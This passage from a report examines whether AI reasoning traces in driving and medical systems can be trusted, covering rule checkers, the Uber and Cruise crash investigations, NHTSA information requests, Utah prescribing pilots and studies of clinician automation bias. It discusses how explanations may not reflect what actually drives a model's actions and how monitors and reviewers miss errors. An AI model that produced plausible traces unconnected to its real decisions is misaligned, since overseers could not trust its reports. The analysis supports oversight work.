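A researcher could distinguish these possibilities with two edits, first changing the red light to a stopped car while leaving the speeds alone, then restoring the light and changing the speeds. Gao and colleagues report neither test.

### A narrower path from text to plan

A language model can also put its intermediate results into a fixed form, such as a checklist, which a doctor can correct before the model gives its answer. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the answer changes to match such corrections. The researchers chose tasks in which a rule determines the answer once the form is complete. In one, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight points as true or false and adding up their weights. The researchers changed some of the marks and asked the model for the grade again.

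They tested 12 models on four tasks. In checking factual claims, the models' verdicts matched their own checklists 72% of the time on average, but matched both the original and the edited checklist only 49% of the time. The most striking failure was in predicting the output of short programs. Qwen3-235B, the largest model, agreed with its own record of the program's steps in 74% of cases, but in only 16% did it also follow the edited record. It probably didn't need the record because it could work out the answer from the program itself. A driving model may also disregard its text, since the better it plans from the images alone, the less it needs the text.

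The models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one, whereas a doctor fixing a checklist would want the opposite. Case selection may partly explain this, because the corrections all involved forms that the model had already got wrong. Stronger instructions to follow the form helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Training one model to prefer answers that followed the edit raised its combined score on the grading task from 52% to 73%. On factual claims, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, but its combined score stayed at about 30%.

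Requiring the model to pass the completed form to a program that applied the rule worked best. The drop after an edit then nearly disappeared in most cases. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the problem was the models' difficulty with the calculation. The experiment can't establish this, because the program also prevented the models from answering directly from the original question. The distinction hardly matters to a designer, since with the program the form determines the answer whichever explanation is right.

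The dose of the anticoagulant apixaban shows how this could work in medicine. The model reads the patient's file and ticks a box for each of the three criteria (age, weight and creatinine) that the patient meets. A short program halves the dose if at least two boxes are ticked. The 82-year-old in the invented case gets three ticks and half the usual dose. If her doctor finds that the weight is out of date and the creatinine result belongs to someone else, she removes two ticks and the program restores the usual dose. Each tick is a reason the doctor can check, and the dose depends on the ticks by construction. But this method requires a rule that someone can write down, and no such rule covers the choice between apixaban and every other treatment.

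Where no rule can complete the plan, a designer can still limit the planner's output to a written instruction. The surgical robot SRT-H, presented in 2025 by a team led by Johns Hopkins University, works this way. Its high-level planner takes camera images and writes the next step of the operation or a correction, such as moving an arm to the left. A separate controller turns the instruction into movements, using its own view of the tissue. In a test on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, the robot completed the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal on all eight without human help.

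The planner influences the controller only through that one-sentence instruction, so an investigator knows exactly what the controller received from it. Senna-2, in contrast, also passes on the language model's hidden states, which nobody can read. The design doesn't guarantee that the controller follows the instruction, because the controller could learn to predict the next step from its own images and make little use of the instruction. Eight successful operations can't rule this out, but an engineer can test it by changing the instruction while keeping the images the same. The instruction also contains only the action to take, so the planner's reasons for choosing it remain as uncertain as before.

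### Checking the plan without the reason

A rule checker tests a plan before the car or clinic carries it out, and it doesn't need the planner's reason for the plan. The red-light example from Gao and colleagues has enough numbers to work through such a check. The checker receives ten planned positions, half a second apart, and the distance to the light. The braking limit in the table is invented.

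| Rule | Planned value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stop before the light | 10.57 m | 11.6 m |
| Brake no harder than the limit | 1.7 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Stay within the target speed | 4.3 m/s | 10 m/s |

The braking value comes from the positions. The car covers 1.20 metres in the fifth half-second and 0.78 in the sixth, so its speed falls from 2.40 to 1.56 m/s, which requires braking at about 1.7 m/s².

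The plan passes all three rules. It would also pass if its stated reason were a braking van, or if it had no stated reason. The checker can certify that the car will stop about a metre before the light without harsh braking, provided that the light is where the input places it and the car follows the trajectory. (Both distances must also start from the same point on the car, or the front bumper could end up past the line.)

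Suppose the planner has learned to brake only when a vehicle ahead does, and the car approaches the same light on an empty road. The planner proposes to continue at 4.34 m/s, which would take the car 21.7 metres in five seconds, well past the light. The checker rejects the plan without any information about the planner's habit. The car then needs a fallback, such as an emergency stop. At 3 m/s² it can stop within 3.1 metres, so the checker has to reject the plan before the car is that close to the light.

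Auditors can also use the rejected plans, provided the log includes both each rejected plan and the one that replaced it. A series of rejections at red lights on empty roads would expose the habit, even if the car never braked hard enough to trigger the on-board recorder.

The certificate is reliable only if the checker's input is correct. If the checker gets the position of the light from the same camera network as the planner, and that network misses the light, the checker will approve the dangerous plan. Using a separate sensor or a map would make a shared mistake less likely. A dose checker that read the patient's details correctly would have stopped the full dose of apixaban for the 82-year-old, even if nobody had noticed that the model had invented its guideline.

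Checkers are weakest in the situations that developers adopted language models to handle, because nobody has written specific rules for those situations. If a police officer waves the car through a red light, the checker would reject the correct plan for breaking the rule about stopping. An engineer can add an exception for police officers, but the checker then needs something to recognise one, and that may well be the language model.

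## What investigators, clinicians and passengers do with records and explanations

Crash investigators were reconstructing the decisions of automated vehicles before any of those vehicles generated written explanations. The most detailed public example comes from Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road on the night of 18 March 2018. The car used separate programs to detect objects, predict their paths and plan its own motion. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the stored outputs of these programs to work out how the car had interpreted the woman during the last 5.6 seconds before impact.

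### Following the labels in the Uber crash

Uber gave the investigators a playback of the car's sensor and motion data, and they built a timeline from it. The table shortens that timeline and converts the speeds to km/h.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Stationary |
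| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for the software to use her positions again, it assumed a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. Neither prediction put her in the car's path until the last second and a half.

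When the software first labelled her a bicycle, the car was about 50 metres away. By a rough calculation, steady braking at about 4 m/s² would have stopped it in that distance, and the software could brake at up to 7 m/s². The sensors had detected her early enough for the car to stop, but the software's prediction was wrong.

The log also records that 1.2 seconds before impact, the software recognised an emergency and began what Uber called action suppression, a one-second pause in which it did not brake while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added the pause because it worried about false alarms. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently.

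These labels are good evidence of the cause because the path predictor received them as input. In this respect, the car was close to a strict chain, in which each step uses the output of the one before. NTSB notes that the prediction also depended on many other factors, and the timeline does not show why the software took a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. Still, the timeline was enough to identify a fault that an engineer could fix. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limit allows even when braking can only make a collision less severe. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told NTSB that the new software would have recognised the woman and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. This is the right kind of test, but the company under investigation supplied the result.

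Some of the most important records concerned the operator rather than the driving software. A camera facing her showed her looking down for long periods, and her phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. The NTSB found that Uber could have used its recordings to check on its operators before the crash but rarely did.

### The same inquiry with a sentence attached

Suppose the car had instead used a driving VLA that writes a sentence at each step. The log would still show when the planned trajectory first slowed, and the stored images would show when the woman became visible. The sentences might read "keep speed, the road is clear", then "keep speed, vehicle in the next lane", then "slow for the cyclist".

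This sequence would look much like Uber's column of labels but would be weaker evidence. A VLA's trajectory generator can respond to the images directly, so it may not have used the label in the sentence. The sentences might also vary by chance, as Alpamayo-R1's usually did when Mayumu and colleagues changed only the random seed.

The investigator would therefore have to rerun the stored steps with changes to the images. She could erase the bicycle, brighten the road or paint in a crosswalk. If the car braked once the bicycle was gone, she would know that the combination of a person and a bicycle had caused the failure. But she would not find a line of code that discards an object's history, so the developer would have to retrain the model and check that this had not made it worse in other situations.

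Investigators could examine rules outside the model as easily as they did in 2018. If a separate safety layer delayed the brakes by a second, its log would show the delay, whatever kind of planner the car used.

### A complete record and an incomplete report

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about six metres.

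The car's data were good enough to explain how a Cruise robotaxi behaved after a collision involving a pedestrian. The engineering firm Exponent found that the car had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and another vehicle, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The car then classified the collision as a side impact, which led it to pull over.

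Regulators had more trouble learning that the car had moved again. Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA in a video call the next morning but did not mention that the car had dragged a pedestrian. They tried to show a video of the dragging, but technical difficulties kept that part from playing, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that the written report Cruise filed that day left out the dragging, as did its ten-day report. Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November.

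California's Department of Motor Vehicles gives a different account of its own meeting with Cruise. The department wrote in its suspension order, included in a filing with the state's utilities regulator, CPUC (2023), that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. It said it learned of the car's later movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise told CalMatters (2023) that it had shown the department the complete video several times. The department stood by its order, and the California Highway Patrol supported its account.

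Cruise paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000 for giving NHTSA a false record. It also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added details to four of them.

A tamper-evident log would have solved only part of this problem. If the car had sent the hash of its last record to an outside body, the DMV could have checked whether a copy of the video was complete. But NHTSA had the complete video while Cruise's written reports were wrong, and anyone at the agency who relied on those reports would have missed the most serious part of the crash. A reasoning trace is also a short narrative that accompanies a much larger record, and it can omit the most important event even if every statement in it is true. Investigators should therefore use the trace to help them find relevant data, never as a substitute for examining the data.

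### What regulators have sought since 2025

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating traffic violations, such as driving through red lights, by Tesla cars using Full Self-Driving (FSD). Tesla has described recent versions of this driver-assistance software as an end-to-end network. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) estimates that the investigation covers 2.88 million vehicles.

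NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter sent that December, required Tesla to provide vehicle logs, video, recordings of the car's central display, and the software and map versions for each reported incident. For each crash, it also required a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline had to include how the system classified the traffic lights and signs, whether those classifications conflicted with the map, what manoeuvre the system planned, and how it showed the plan to the driver. NHTSA later extended the deadline for part of the response to 23 February 2026.

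The timeline resembles the one the NTSB built for the Uber crash, and it suits a system with separate parts. An end-to-end planner can choose a trajectory without ever classifying a traffic light. Its maker could train an extra output that labels the light, or a probe that reads the colour from internal states, but the label might not match what the trajectory was based on. If the timeline showed "red light, correctly classified" followed by a plan to continue, it would lead investigators to suspect the planning stage, when the part of the model that drives the car might never have detected the light.

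NHTSA came closer to asking for reasons when it investigated Waymo's driverless cars for passing stopped school buses. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency asked for a brief explanation of the "decision-making" behind each incident, along with video and synchronised drawings of the car's planned paths and the predicted movements of other road users. If the video did not make the behaviour "fully interpretable", Waymo had to add views of other elements that had influenced the decision. NHTSA had asked Waymo for the same kind of explanation in an earlier investigation.

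A company could answer with an engineer's analysis or, if its planner produced one, a reasoning trace. But the request is for elements that *influenced* the decision, meaning its causes, so an untested trace would not satisfy it. The company might satisfy it by rerunning the planner with the bus's stop sign removed.

The investigation could produce a result without such an explanation. A week after the letter, Waymo notified NHTSA that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software, according to NTSB, which was conducting its own investigation. Video of a car passing a stopped school bus is enough to show that the car needs fixing, but engineers still need to know the cause to fix it.

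In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to Tesla about crashes in poor visibility. Internet Info Agency's *U.S. Regulators Probe Tesla FSD in Low-Visibility Crash, May Impose $139M Fine* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA was looking for what people at Tesla knew and what they told the public. It formally requested an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had earlier handed over privately (Electrek, 2026). It also asked Tesla to say whether each of 15 marketing statements implied more capability than the system has.

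Other recent inquiries concern reporting and paperwork. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) concerns Tesla crash reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) examines the technical data that Tesla used to certify a car with no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition about Tesla robotaxis speeding in school zones, which a member of the public supported with three links to videos, and people outside the company rarely have more evidence than that.

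No public investigation of a vehicle in 2025 or 2026 appears to have depended on a reasoning trace. Reasoning traces are not mentioned in any of the twelve requests in the Waymo letter or in the list of events for Tesla's timeline. NHTSA's definition of a document is broad enough to cover stored traces, so a manufacturer that kept relevant ones would probably have to produce them. How much weight an investigator or a court would give them is still unknown.

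### What Utah's reviews can detect

In a Utah pilot that began in October 2026, physicians review the decisions of Nolla Health's acne software in bulk instead of investigating single failures. The software can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. According to Bruce, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review decisions afterwards, and after that they check a weekly sample.

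The first stage can stop a bad prescription, while the later ones can only find it after the patient has received it. All three can easily miss a rare error. If a fraction *p* of prescriptions is wrong and a physician reviews *n* of them, the chance that the reviews include at least one wrong prescription is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table gives this chance for three error rates, assuming one prescription per patient and independent errors.

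| True error rate | Within the first 100 patients | Within the first 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The first 500 reviews would almost certainly reveal a common fault. If they turned up no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). At that rate, about 60 of the next 10,000 patients would receive wrong prescriptions.

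The value of the weekly sample depends on its size. Suppose the software writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, one of which is wrong, and a physician checks 20 at random. The physician has a 2% chance of seeing the wrong prescription each week, so finding the first one would take 50 weeks on average. By then, about 50 patients would have received a wrong prescription.

A targeted sample would work much better than a random one if the reviewers had some idea where the errors were. Suppose all the errors fall among the 2% of patients who use a certain other medicine, and the error rate in that group is 5%. Reviewing 60 cases from the group would give a 95% chance of finding an error, while a random sample would need about 3,000 reviews to do as well. Reviewers can target the group if the log stores each patient's other medicines in a searchable form.

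The reviews also apply only to the software version that made the decisions. If Nolla updated the model after the 500th patient, the clean record would be weak evidence of how the new version performs, and restarting the first stage would be a sensible precaution. For now, the short list of skin treatments probably protects patients more than the sampling does, because it limits the harm a wrong choice can do.

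An earlier Utah pilot lets software from Doctronic renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, and physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. Even if they find no errors in those 250, the true error rate could still be up to 1.2%. Errors could do more harm than with acne cream, because patients take some of these medicines by mouth every day for years.

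All these calculations assume that the physician recognises every error she sees. If she recognised only half, the 39% chance of detecting a one-in-a-thousand error in the first 500 patients would fall to 22%. Experiments on readers could show how often reviewers notice errors and whether written reasons help them.

### Ratings by physicians and lay people

Besides their experiments on exam questions, Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. Each of the three models answered every question, for a total of 90 answers, and the raters did not know which model had written each one. The table gives some of the average scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

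| Rating | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The physicians saw a clear difference in accuracy between the three models, but the lay people trusted all three about equally and found the least accurate one the easiest to understand. The physicians' scores for logic hardly differed between the models, so a reader who took logical writing as a sign of accuracy would have missed the difference in accuracy.

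Within each model's 30 answers, lay trust correlated with physician-rated accuracy at only 0.03 for GPT-5 and 0.12 for Claude, but at 0.47 for Gemini. For GPT-5 and Gemini, lay trust also rose with the physicians' scores for logic (0.50 and 0.45), as one would expect if lay readers judge an answer by its coherence. However, the paper reports 45 such correlations, of which eight were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two.

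The ratings were also noisy. The reliability of the panels' average scores was 0.49 for the physicians and 0.50 for the lay people, where 1 would mean perfectly repeatable averages. Even two panels that agreed completely on the underlying quality would therefore show a correlation of only about 0.5. Gemini's correlation of 0.47 is close to that maximum, while the values for GPT-5 and Claude suggest a real lack of agreement.

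Afolabi and colleagues describe the physicians' scores as assessments of faithfulness, but a physician who reads an answer can judge only whether it is correct and coherent. Nobody inserted errors into the answers, so the ratings don't show whether either group would have caught a dangerous error.

### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomised 44 physicians in Pakistan into two equal groups. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For one group, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

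Physicians whose advice contained errors in three cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given unaltered advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 20.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. The physicians were free to ignore the advice and had been trained to evaluate such output critically, so training alone is evidently not a sufficient safeguard.

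Both groups received advice from a language model, so the trial does not show whether the written reasons made the errors easier or harder to spot. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested explanations directly in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, but they used an image model that wrote no text. They gave 457 US clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure, including chest X-rays, some with an AI diagnosis. Half the clinicians also saw an explanation, in which colours marked the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model.

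Some of the diagnoses came from deliberately biased models, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. A prescribing model that picks a cream by age has the same kind of fault.

| AI diagnosis | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI, and the biased models lowered it by about eleven points. Explanations recovered only about two of those points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), even though they marked irrelevant parts of the image when the model was biased. They may have helped a little, but they clearly did not make up the loss.

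A written rationale could work better than a coloured patch, because a clinician can more easily check "not pregnant" against the patient's file. But it could also work worse, because a language model can write a convincing medical reason for a choice it based on age. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a study in which text made lay readers more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, which suggests that this risk is serious. To test it directly, researchers could give one group of clinicians treatment plans with the model's reasons and another group the same plans without them, make a known share of the plans wrong, and count how many wrong plans each group approved. Utah's reviewers could take part if the organisers mixed planted errors into the weekly sample and caught them before they reached patients. The result would also provide the missing figure for how many errors the reviewers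 recognise.

### Passengers and supervising drivers

Passengers have less time than clinicians and usually have no file to check. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people simulated drives in which an automated car explained what it was doing. The car drove identically whether its explanations were right or wrong. When they were wrong, people felt less comfortable relying on the car, wanted more control, were less satisfied and rated its driving ability lower. These effects were stronger when the errors were more serious.

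In the sample that Yu and colleagues collected, plans that contradicted a reliable trace were unsafe far more often than plans that matched one. So it may be reasonable for a passenger to trust a car's driving less when it announces a left turn and then goes right.

A driver who has to supervise the car needs to know what it is about to do more urgently than why. In its investigation of Tesla, NHTSA treats a late or inaccurate indication of the car's next action as part of the alleged defect. If the car displays "Continuing through the junction" three seconds before a red light, the driver can check that plan against the light and act, without knowing anything about the model. "The light is green, so I will continue" also shows how the car has misread the light, which might help her notice the error or might lead her to look away from the light. Kaufman and colleagues kept the driving the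 same, so their experiment could not show which is more likely when a convincing explanation accompanies a dangerous manoeuvre.
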